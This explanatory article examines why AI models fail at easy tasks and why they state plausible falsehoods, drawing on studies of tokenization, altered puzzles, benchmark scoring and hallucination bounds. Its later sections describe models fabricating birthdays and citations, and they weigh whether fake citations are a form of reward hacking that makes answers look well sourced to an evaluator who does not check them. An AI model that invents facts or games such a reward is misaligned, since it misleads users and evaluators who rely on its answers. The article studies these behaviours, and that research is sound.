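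A rising variance share doesn't necessarily mean a model is getting worse. Suppose squared bias falls from 0.20 to 0.05 and variance from 0.20 to 0.10. Total error falls from 0.40 to 0.15, but the variance share rises from one half to two-thirds. The model has improved on both measures, though its remaining failures are harder to predict.

Hägele and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained small models to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. In effect, they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably over many steps. This is a toy problem, and the Qwen3 models were much smaller than the leading models of 2026, so neither result shows how the largest models behave.

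#### Averaging many answers

In the last test, the researchers collected 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. With $E$ answers in a group, variance fell in proportion to $1/E$ and bias did not move, as theory predicts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{E}.$$

If squared bias and variance were each 0.10, averaging 32 answers would lower the error from 0.20 to about 0.103. Further answers would gain almost nothing, since nearly all the remaining error is bias, which is the same every time. Averaging is also impractical for many agents, because one that has already sent an email or deleted a file can't go back and average several attempts.

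### How often do repeated runs agree?

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, has collected a much larger set of repeated runs. It gives AIs software tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed its results for 26 AIs and 228 tasks.

In a simple statistical model, the chance of success depends only on the AI and on how long the task takes humans, and every run is independent. All of one AI's runs on a task should then have the same outcome in about 60% of cases. This figure is already high because very short tasks nearly always succeed and very long ones nearly always fail. The runs actually all agreed in 83% of cases.

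Suppose an AI succeeds half the time on tasks that take people an hour. If every such task were a coin toss, five runs at the same task would all agree only about 6% of the time, whereas they would always agree if the AI always solved half of the tasks and never solved the other half. The extra agreement in METR's data means that the AI's behavior is a good deal closer to the second case than the simple model implies. Much of the apparent randomness in a 50% success rate therefore comes from differences between tasks that take people equally long. This fits the Swiss cheese picture, in which an AI fails consistently on particular tasks and their difficulty for people doesn't reveal which ones.

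Because repeated runs of one task largely duplicate each other, Nguyen and Fithian's estimates give less weight to each run when an AI has attempted the same task many times. For the same reason, a tester with a limited budget would learn more about a model's overall ability from new tasks than from more runs of the old ones. However, only repeated runs can show whether a model's failures on a task are random or repeatable.

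The 83% includes tasks on which every run succeeded, so it isn't the share of failures that are repeatable. It also depends on the mix of tasks. METR's range up to about 30 hours of human work, so many are far too easy or far too hard for a given AI. Agreement was lower in early results from the Princeton project. Depending on the agent, all five runs agreed on 52% to 72% of questions in *Consistency on GAIA* and on 31% to 77% of tasks in *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

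Runs can also agree for reasons unrelated to the model's abilities. Zhao, who uses METR's data to study whether the risk of failure changes during a task, points out that runs launched together share infrastructure. If a server problem makes them all fail, the failure looks repeatable. Comparing runs from different batches avoids this.

Even so, the random part is large enough to matter. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, who used the same data to estimate the length at which an AI has an even chance of succeeding four times in a row. On average, this length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, or about 25 minutes for an AI with a time horizon of one hour. If every failure were repeatable, the two lengths would be equal. If all tasks of the same length had the same chance of success, the second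 would be about eight times shorter on a curve that Zhao uses as an illustration.

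## Why do models fail at easy things?

When a model fails the same task on every run, the cause must be something about the task or the parameters that training produced, not chance. Researchers have proposed several causes. Most are compatible, so a single wrong answer can have more than one.

### Tokens hide letters and digits

GPT-4's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model receives these as the numbers 496, 675 and 15717, as the blogger legoktm showed in *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024). The numbers don't show that the first piece contains one r and the last contains two, so the model has to learn this from text that spells words out. When legoktm put spaces between the letters, making each its own token, ChatGPT counted three r's, though this hadn't always worked before.

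The newest models apparently still process text as tokens. The programmer Simon Willison describes a test of seven OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6. Each of the 31 sample texts had the same token count across all seven models, which suggests that they share a tokenizer.

Tokens make counting letters harder but not impossible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the number of r's in a word is the sum of the numbers in its tokens:

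$$n_r(\text{strawberry}) = n_r(\text{str}) + n_r(\text{aw}) + n_r(\text{berry}) = 1 + 0 + 2 = 3.$$

Since the list of tokens is finite, a model could in principle store the count for each one and add them up.

Tokenization does not seem to be the main reason models miscount the letters in a word, though it seems to matter more when they have to locate a letter. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on both tasks. When asked how often a letter occurs in a word, the models were right 77% of the time on average. Their success had almost no correlation with the number of tokens in the word (−0.05), but correlated more strongly with the word's length (−0.21) and the true count (−0.31). Accuracy was only 44% when the models had to find the position of a letter's first occurrence, and 32% for its last. On these position questions, GPT-4o's errors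 depended more on the length of the token containing the letter than on any other factor the paper measured.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, asked seven models to count either one word or one letter in a short paragraph, with five tries at each paragraph. Six models got the word count right at least once for 95% or more of the paragraphs, but the letter count for 30% or fewer. Part of this gap must arise because a paragraph contains far more e's than copies of any one word. The seventh model, OpenAI's o1, also reads text as tokens rather than letters, yet it solved every paragraph of both kinds.

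Tokenizers also split long numbers. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) cites studies in which models' handling of numbers depended on how the tokenizer split them. This may contribute to mistakes such as ranking 9.11 above 9.9. Tokenization can't explain the car-wash answers, which don't depend on any letter or digit.

### Likely answers are easier to produce

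*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues that because language models are trained to predict internet text, they should do better when the right answer is a common kind of text, even in tasks where how common it is ought to be irrelevant. The paper then tests GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks.

GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages in a simple cipher correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. It also counted 30 letters correctly but answered 30 when given 29 letters. The number 30 occurs much more often than 29 in ordinary text.

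Bayes' rule shows how this could happen:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer}).$$

The first factor on the right is how well an answer fits the coded message, and the second is how common the answer is as text. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second makes no difference. But if a model decodes imprecisely, the right answer might fit only ten times better than a wrong one that is a hundred times more common, which makes the wrong answer ten times more probable. These errors read well because the model favours text that resembles normal prose. For example, GPT-4 decoded a coded version of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

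That message used a shift of 12 letters. GPT-4 decoded the same sentence correctly with a shift of 13, which is over 100 times more common on the internet, so the rarity of the task matters as well as the rarity of the answer. GPT-4 also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. When McCoy and colleagues changed the numbers to 7/5 and 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. Someone who can do the first calculation can do the second, so few users would think to check it.

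In 2023 McCoy and colleagues considered only the effects of pretraining. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, an early reasoning model. Most of the gap in accuracy between common and rare tasks had disappeared. The model formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for first letters. A gap reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking the model to sort words that all began with the letter i into reverse alphabetical order. The likelihood of the answer still strongly affected accuracy, which on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

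The theory's advantage is that it predicted failures before anyone had seen them. However, it predicts only that errors will be more common for some kinds of answer, not which of two equally unlikely messages o1 will get wrong.

### Familiar patterns override the stated facts

In an old puzzle, a man has to take a fox, a chicken and a sack of corn across a river in a boat that can carry him and only one of them at a time. Salesforce's *Jagged Intelligence in the Enterprise* gives a version in which the boat can carry him and three other things, so one crossing is enough. Two leading reasoning models of the time gave the old seven-crossing solution. One wrote that it was assuming the usual limit of one item, although the question stated a limit of three.

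This is one of 225 questions in SIMPLE, Salesforce's benchmark of easy reasoning problems. Salesforce reports that reasoning models improved performance by about 30% but are still far from solving the benchmark. A question counted as easy if at least 10% of high-school students could be expected to solve it within an hour. That is a loose standard, but most of the questions are easier than it requires.

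Another SIMPLE question is "Where does Thanksgiving come before Christmas?" In the familiar riddle, Christmas comes before Thanksgiving, and the answer is "in the dictionary". OpenAI's o3-mini wrote several times in its reasoning that "Christmas" comes first alphabetically, but after 34 seconds it still answered "in the dictionary". With a setting that made it reason for longer, the same model answered correctly after 49 seconds.

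#### Puzzles made trivial

Malek and colleagues tested the effect more carefully. They took 97 well-known puzzles and changed each one as little as possible so that the answer became obvious. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and the task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, and the proof takes some thought. The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, and then all the chameleons are maroon.

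A model might fail the easy version because it can't do the reasoning, or because the text resembles a puzzle with a different answer. To test these explanations, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles with a new setting but the same logic. For example, they replaced the chameleons with football fans who change teams. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

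| Model | Original puzzle (97) | Easy version (97) | Easy version (64) | Easy version in a new setting (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 33 | 52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 55 | 63 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 67 | 73 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 55 | 66 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 75 | 80 |

Every model did worse on the easy versions of the 97 puzzles than on the originals, and every model improved when the setting was new. GPT-4o solved about 12 more puzzles out of 64 in the new setting, which is hard to explain except by the easy versions' resemblance to the originals. But o3 solved only about three more and still got a fifth of its answers wrong in the new setting, so resemblance can't be the whole explanation. These models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

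The written solutions are more direct evidence. Malek and colleagues found material that belonged to the original puzzle in 38 of o1's 97 solutions, and 22 of those reproduced the original solution almost exactly. On the chameleon question, o1 correctly answered "yes" but never mentioned pairing purple with yellow. Instead, it worked through the algebra that proves the original puzzle impossible, found no contradiction, and treated that as proof that the answer was yes.

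*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with 25 puzzles and 149 altered versions. The best of the eleven models tested were nearly perfect on the originals but much worse on the altered versions, where people outperformed them. Qwen 2.5 7B, the best of five open models, got fewer than half the answers right.

A tutor who received the chameleon question with one number changed might reasonably suspect a typing error and answer the famous version. Some of the models' failures may be similar, since the well-known puzzle is what most people mean to ask. But a good tutor would mention the discrepancy, and the models often did not. Sometimes the wording rules out a typing error. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a variant of the rabbit puzzle behind the Fibonacci numbers in which the pair of rabbits is "permanently infertile". An ordinary model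 answered that there would still be two rabbits. A reasoning model dismissed the literal meaning as trivial, assumed that the rabbits were only temporarily infertile, and calculated the Fibonacci numbers.

More reasoning usually helps, but it doesn't always make a model rely less on what sounds plausible. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on sentences with many nested clauses, some describing likely events and others unlikely ones. On hard questions about some of the most deeply nested sentences, reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 18% to 59% for likely events and from 16% to 61% for unlikely ones. Gemini and DeepSeek improved more on likely events than on unlikely ones.

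The car-wash question is probably another example. Advice about whether to walk or drive 50 metres nearly always favours walking, and it is easy to miss that the car has to be at the car wash.

#### Irrelevant details in school arithmetic

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives an example from Apple researchers in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review). Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The smaller kiwis still count, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. In school problems, "but five of them" usually introduces something to subtract, so a model that follows the pattern would answer 185. All the models the Apple team tested did substantially worse when problems contained irrelevant details like this.

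The same project, GSM-Symbolic, also tested whether models depended on the exact names and numbers in GSM8K, a public collection of school arithmetic problems. The Apple team turned 100 problems into templates and generated 50 variants of each. The 25 models generally did worse on the variants, and the team concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

Długosz and colleagues think this conclusion went too far. They retested 20 of the models, all with openly available parameters, and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, which the Apple team had denied, and this difference accounted for half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the effect stopped being significant whenever the researchers changed the format of the worked examples in the prompt. The reanalysis shows that the evidence for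 memorised wording was much weaker than it had seemed. The other 12 models may still have been affected, because with only 100 original problems, a real but modest drop could easily fail to reach significance.

Długosz and colleagues didn't retest the irrelevant details, but Malek and colleagues ran a similar test with logic problems about people exchanging objects. When they added 60 irrelevant sentences to problems that already mentioned one unneeded person, the share that DeepSeek R1 solved within five tries fell from 75% to 50%. The share for o1 fell only from 50% to 45%, and one model improved. With about 20 problems in each group, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

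### Laboratories train some abilities more than others

The Decoder reports that Karpathy sees two groups of people talking past each other. One has tried free chatbots or ChatGPT's voice mode and seen them fumble simple questions. The other pays for the newest coding models, which can work for an hour and coherently restructure an entire program. He thinks both groups are describing real behavior. The contrast fits his view that reinforcement learning is efficient only where feedback is automatic, since there is no clear pass-or-fail test for good writing or sensible advice.

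The free voice mode and the paid coding tool he compares come from the same company but use different models, so the gap in their performance doesn't show that a single model is uneven. To show that, he would need cases in which the same model does well at code and badly at something simpler, as the models in the car-wash test did.

Even where results can be checked, someone has to set up the training. Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how laborious this is in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. To improve a model in a particular programming language or a niche of medicine, researchers find or generate a lot of text about it, clean it, remove duplicates and paraphrase it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they build many simulated environments where it can practise a narrow set of tasks. Models should therefore be most capable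 in the areas where a laboratory has chosen to do this work, but users have no list of those areas.

Developers also patch individual failures once they become famous. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports signs that developers trained recent models on the question of how many r's are in "strawberry". In November 2025, the leading models answered it correctly, but they could still miscount letters in a misspelled version of the word or in a made-up word.

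Uneven training explains the car-wash answers better than the strawberry ones, because hardly anyone builds practice environments for errands. But counting letters and comparing decimals are about as easy to check as a task can be, and Uzan and Pinter generated their letter-counting answers with one-line computer functions. So models won't necessarily be good at a task just because it is checkable, and a lot depends on what laboratories chose to train. Laboratories rarely disclose this in detail, so an outsider can attribute any success to targeted training and any failure to the lack of it, which makes the theory hard to test.

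### Networks may learn local rules

Uneven practice would matter less if models always learned general procedures. A child who has learned to add in columns can add numbers she has never seen. A network may instead learn many narrow rules, each of which works for cases that were common in training.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters internally encode how many times a letter occurs in a word. Such a model passes text through a series of layers, each of which transforms long lists of numbers. The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the letter count from those numbers. At most layers the probes were right more than 80% of the time, even for words they hadn't seen and even when the model's own answer was wrong. The models answered correctly roughly a third of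 the time, about the same as guessing between 1, 2 and 3.

The models had the information but didn't use it. Gemma and Qwen models nearly always answered "1", and LLaMA models spread their answers almost evenly. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer raised the probability of "1" by about 30% on average when the right answer was something else. Answering "1" has some basis, because a letter that occurs in an English word usually occurs only once. It is also what McCoy and colleagues would predict, since it favors the common answer. Larger versions of the models were no better at counting, and neither were most post-trained ones.

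The result weakens the idea that tokens cause letter-counting errors, at least in small models. However, Datta and colleagues made the models answer immediately, without spelling the word out first. A successful probe doesn't prove that the model has finished counting, because the probe may do part of the counting itself.

The same doubt applies to research on arithmetic. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, cites a study by Darade and Thorat, who recovered what looked like the intermediate results of calculations inside a model but didn't find the model passing them along the routes they tested.

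Tsiokos designed a game in which every intermediate result is known. A small network is given a board with four weights placed in five slots and must forecast what kind of board comes next. The forecast depends only on the total weight in slot 1 and on a hidden switch set by earlier boards. After the network had trained on forecasts alone, a probe could read the total for slot 1 with 97–98% accuracy, but the totals for the other slots with only 5–10%. The network had learned to add up the weights only in the slot that affected its forecast, although all five totals require the same kind of addition.

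The network's average error was tiny, but on sequences that Tsiokos built to test its memory, its worst forecasts were about as wrong as if it had the switch's position backwards. It also tended to misread boards on which slot 1 was close to the boundary between two categories. Giving the network exact totals reduced these misreadings but didn't remove every failure. This pattern closely resembles Swiss cheese capability. However, the network is far smaller than any language model, and Tsiokos leaves open whether the same thing happens in larger networks.

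### Do models lack something that people have?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the problem is deeper than any of these causes. Mitchell quotes him saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that this is "a very fundamental thing". Ng similarly points out that a typical person has read vastly less than a leading model and practised far less with computers, but can adapt to a much wider range of tasks.

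This fits the altered puzzles well, because a model that had learned to reason about river crossings in general would have accounted for the size of the boat. But it mostly measures the gap between models and people, without explaining why people generalise better or predicting which easy task a model will fail next. The gap can also narrow, as o1's success with unusual acronyms shows.

Mitchell argues that the gap arises because people actively seek information and intervene in the world, while a language model learns by predicting the next token. People also have bodies, a sense of self, and drives of their own, and they care about the consequences of their actions. Mitchell accepts that language captures an enormous amount about the physical and social worlds, but she claims that models' strange errors show that their internal picture of the world, if they have one, is unlike ours.

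The car wash example fits her argument, since anyone who has washed a car knows that it has to be there. But in Jo's trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually answered correctly when given extra instructions, so it had learned the relevant fact from text but failed to use it without them. A body wouldn't obviously help with ciphers or letter counts either. The point about concern for consequences may apply more widely, because people who have to live with an answer tend to reread the question.

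Another reply is that human ability is uneven too. McCoy and colleagues compare the models' weaknesses with the blind spot in each human eye and with back pain, which biologists partly attribute to walking upright on a spine that evolved for four legs. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reviews evidence that models share many human biases. For example, early information influences them too much, and they can give different answers when the same choice is described differently. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), models averaged 96% on standard probability exercises and 59% on counterintuitive ones, which people also tend to get wrong.

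People and models sometimes fail on the same questions. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared them on 160 questions that asked for the best explanation of something. People got 84.6% right on questions that at least three-quarters of the models answered correctly, but only 48.7%, no better than guessing, on questions that at least three-quarters got wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux found a much weaker match between ChatGPT's mistakes and human difficulty in school mathematics. Models may resemble people most where both rely on a sense of what is plausible, and least where people would apply a simple procedure such as counting.

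So unevenness alone doesn't set models apart, but people's weaknesses are familiar to other people. Almost everyone struggles to multiply long numbers in their head, so people use calculators. Offices don't have procedures for catching someone who converts Celsius to Fahrenheit perfectly but can't multiply by 7/5, because people rarely fail that way.

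## Why do models state plausible falsehoods?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai was born in the autumn.

A model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" has everything it needs to count them correctly. DeepSeek-V3 probably could not have worked out Kalai's birthday, but it could have declined to answer.

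### Good predictions can make false sentences

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) traces the problem to pretraining. Its example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A model that predicts text well must give many such sentences a reasonable probability, just as a phone keyboard should treat "sandwich" as likely after "tuna". But if the model uses the same probabilities to write new sentences, nearly all the lunches it describes will be made up.

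A model can't work out a person's birthday from other facts by following a rule, as it can a sum, so Kalai and Vempala call facts of this kind arbitrary. A model's error rate on arbitrary facts depends on how many of them are missing from the training text. Kalai and Vempala estimate how many are missing with a method that goes back to Alan Turing.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't include that person's birthday. So a new statement from the same source has about a 20% chance of being about someone whose birthday the model has never seen. A model that imitates the source will state birthdays for such people about as often, but it can only guess the dates. So if 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once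 in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

### The "Is it valid?" problem

Kalai and Vempala's original result didn't cover questions from users or answers such as "I don't know". In 2025, Kalai and colleagues added both and derived the result from a more general one that compares writing text with judging it.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" divides a finite set of plausible strings of text into valid strings, $\mathcal{V}$, and errors, $\mathcal{E}$. The two sets contain $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ strings, respectively. The training text follows a probability distribution $p$, and the paper generously assumes that this text contains no errors. The pretrained model has its own distribution, $\hat{p}$. Its error rate, $\text{err}$, is the total probability that $\hat{p}$ gives to strings in $\mathcal{E}$.

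Now imagine a yes-or-no test. Half of the test strings are valid ones drawn from $p$, and the other half are errors drawn at random, each with the same probability. The task is to say whether each string is valid. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test if we count a string as valid when $\hat{p}$ gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The share of test strings that this classifier gets wrong is $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, where "iiv" stands for "Is it valid?". Kalai and colleagues prove that

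$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

The quantity $\delta$ is the absolute difference between the total probabilities that $\hat{p}$ and $p$ give to the strings the model rates above the threshold. It should be small after pretraining, because a model with a large $\delta$ could improve its predictions by scaling its probabilities for those strings up or down.

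The factor of two comes from the two kinds of mistake a classifier can make:

- It may accept an error. Each error makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, but the model writes an accepted one with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, which is more than twice as much.
- It may reject valid strings. If these make up a share $q$ of the training text, they make up $q/2$ of the test. The model must also give a total probability of about $q$, to within $\delta$, to strings below the threshold. Valid strings can account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of this, since there are only $|\mathcal{V}|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The rest must go to errors.

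Suppose for now that the model has to name a date for one person whose birthday it has never seen. One date is valid and the other 364 are errors. With no information, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong on half of the test. No date is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound is then $1 - 1/364$, or about 99.7%, which is almost exactly the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

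The general result lets researchers apply what they already know about classifiers. Correct spelling follows patterns that a classifier can learn, so models rarely misspell words. Other errors, such as miscounted letters, can arise because a model is badly suited to the task.

#### How strong is the birthday bound?

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove a more specific bound that holds with at least 99% probability:

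$$\text{err} \geq s - \frac{2}{|\mathcal{E}_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $s$ is the share of them whose fact occurs only once, and $|\mathcal{E}_c|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. If $s$ is 20% and $\delta$ is zero, the bound is about 18% for 100 million examples and 8% for a million. The familiar "at least 20%" is therefore an approximation for very large training sets. The bound can't be raised much, because Kalai and colleagues show that some training method achieves an error rate of about 20% with $\delta$ equal to zero.

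The theory correctly predicts that models will rarely be wrong about Einstein's birthday or the capitals of countries, which appear many times in the training text. It is worse at explaining invented references to books and articles. Most publications appear repeatedly in catalogues, on authors' web pages and in other papers' reference lists, so the bound gives little reason to expect invented references, yet models are notorious for them. This doesn't contradict a lower bound, since a model can make more errors than the minimum. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the paper, published in Nature, suggests that neural networks are simply less reliable than a database of titles. That is plausible, but it means that invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, need a different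 explanation from errors about birthdays.

### Why hallucination isn't inevitable

Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala write that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable. A program would never hallucinate if it looked up a fixed list of questions in a database, did sums with a calculator, and answered "I don't know" to everything else.

Such a program is not constrained by the bound because it imitates ordinary text poorly. Suppose a model always answers "I don't know" when asked for the unseen birthday, but the people in its training text always give a date. Then $\delta$ is 1 and the right-hand side of the inequality is below zero, so any error rate satisfies it.

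Kalai and colleagues call a model calibrated when $\delta$ is small, meaning that the probabilities it assigns to pieces of text roughly match how often such text occurs, not that its stated confidence matches its success rate. A model that says "I don't know" far more often than people do online is badly calibrated in this sense, even if it is honest about what it knows.

The bound applies to pretrained models, and post-training moves them away from imitating internet text. Adding more "I don't know"s to the pretraining data wouldn't solve the problem, because the bound already accounts for them. A model could learn from such data how often people decline to answer, but it also has to decline when it itself lacks the fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's own summary of the research, also says that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain.

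### Grading that rewards guessing

Although models can learn to abstain, they still guess after post-training. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how developers grade them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model is 30% sure of an answer, guessing earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Even guessing a birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, earns more on average than abstaining.

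Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA and SWE-bench, gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its rubric might still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a falsehood. Developers use scores like these to choose training data, methods and finished models, so they can end up favoring models that guess over models that admit uncertainty. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, but it attempted almost all of them and got over three-quarters of the set wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

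The remedy they propose is to deduct points for errors and to tell the model how many. The question would state a confidence threshold $t$, and a wrong answer would cost $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model has a chance $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

This is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. Abstaining always scores zero, so the best policy is to answer only when confidence exceeds the announced threshold.

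| Announced threshold | Penalty for an error | Expected score when 30% sure | Expected score when 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.00 | −1.00 |

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that several national exams have used. Kalai and colleagues' main addition is to state the threshold in the question. Without it, developers would have to agree on how bad an error is, which varies a lot with the use. An invented weight limit for a lift could kill someone, while making up the meaning of an acronym usually does little harm.

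#### Would developers adopt a safeguard?

In the Nature paper, Kalai and colleagues tested whether grading could discourage a developer from making a model more careful. They ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with and without a safeguard, in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent.

Judging by the published scores, GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%. But its accuracy also fell, from 49% to 42%, because the safeguard discarded some right answers. The other three models also lost accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four. With a one-point penalty for errors, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

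When the question included the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. This is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because when errors carried no penalty, the safeguard was a different version that picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

Announcing the penalty made the models more cautious, but with penalties of three or nine points, all four still scored below zero without the safeguard. They would have done better by never answering.

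The experiment shows that scoring models on accuracy can make a useful safeguard look bad. It changed the prompts and the scoring but didn't train any models, so it doesn't show how much hallucination would fall if laboratories changed their benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that behaves well when given one may still misjudge the stakes of an ordinary question.

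### A test with fake citations

The statistical account by Kalai and colleagues names both inability and incentives as causes of hallucination. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, criticises it for not separating the two empirically. Naboulsi tried to separate them using fake citations, which an evaluator could easily mistake for real ones without checking. "Reward hacking" means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse at the goal itself. Here the stand-in would be an answer that looks well sourced.

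Naboulsi published the predictions and the analysis plan before querying any model. The 900 questions covered US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third were about well-known works, a third about real but obscure works, and a third about works that didn't exist. A model probably can't recall an obscure work and certainly can't recall a nonexistent one, so if inability alone caused fabrication, models should behave similarly on both. Naboulsi reasoned that incentives would make the behavior differ, and predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most for the obscure works.

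The main analysis used 12 open-weight models. Naboulsi tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and OLMo 2 13B, each as a pretrained model and after each of three successive stages of post-training. Each model answered every question under four prompts, which gave 43,200 answers. Naboulsi then used databases and a language model with web search to check whether the cited works existed.

#### What post-training changed

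On questions about obscure works, the estimated share of answers with a fake citation rose from 4.8% for pretrained models to 56.7% after the last stage of post-training. Naboulsi had predicted a steeper increase for obscure works than for well-known ones, but the difference was not significant. The study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. Adding three more models raised that chance to 83%, and the effect still didn't appear.

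This is only weak evidence against the incentive explanation. An evaluator who never checks sources would reward a fake citation equally whether the cited work is well known, obscure or nonexistent, so it isn't clear that incentives should produce the pattern Naboulsi predicted.

Most of the increase had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, when models learn to imitate example replies. That stage doesn't reward models for their own answers, so rewards during training can't be the whole explanation. The pretrained models' low rates are also weak evidence of honesty, because these models hardly cited anything. Only 5% of the pretrained OLMo model's answers contained a citation, compared with 76% for the final version.

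#### What the prompt changed

The clearest result came from changing only the prompt. When the prompt asked for at least two citations, the share of post-trained models' answers that contained a fake citation rose from 34% to 74%. For three pretrained models, that share fell from 9% to under 1%, but for a fourth, Qwen2.5-72B, it rose from 48% to 72%.

Post-trained models gave fake citations in 74% of answers when the prompt asked for citations, but in about 45% when another prompt asked for an answer of similar length without mentioning sources. The second prompt was used to test whether asking for citations leads to more mistakes simply because it produces longer answers.

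The number of citations explains a good part of the effect, though. Naboulsi also trained a simple scorer on surface features such as the number of citations, their format, and whether author and journal names looked plausible. It scored the final OLMo model's answers higher than the pretrained model's in 86% of pairs, but in only 52% when both answers had the same number of citations. A reward that counted citations without checking them would therefore favour the models that invented more of them.

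Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". Post-trained models are better at following instructions, and a model that tries to give two citations when it can recall none may make them up. Separating this from reward hacking would require changing the rewards during training. The prompts suggest that instructions can also make models cite less. When a prompt said that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, 32% of answers contained any citation, compared with 68% under the neutral prompt.

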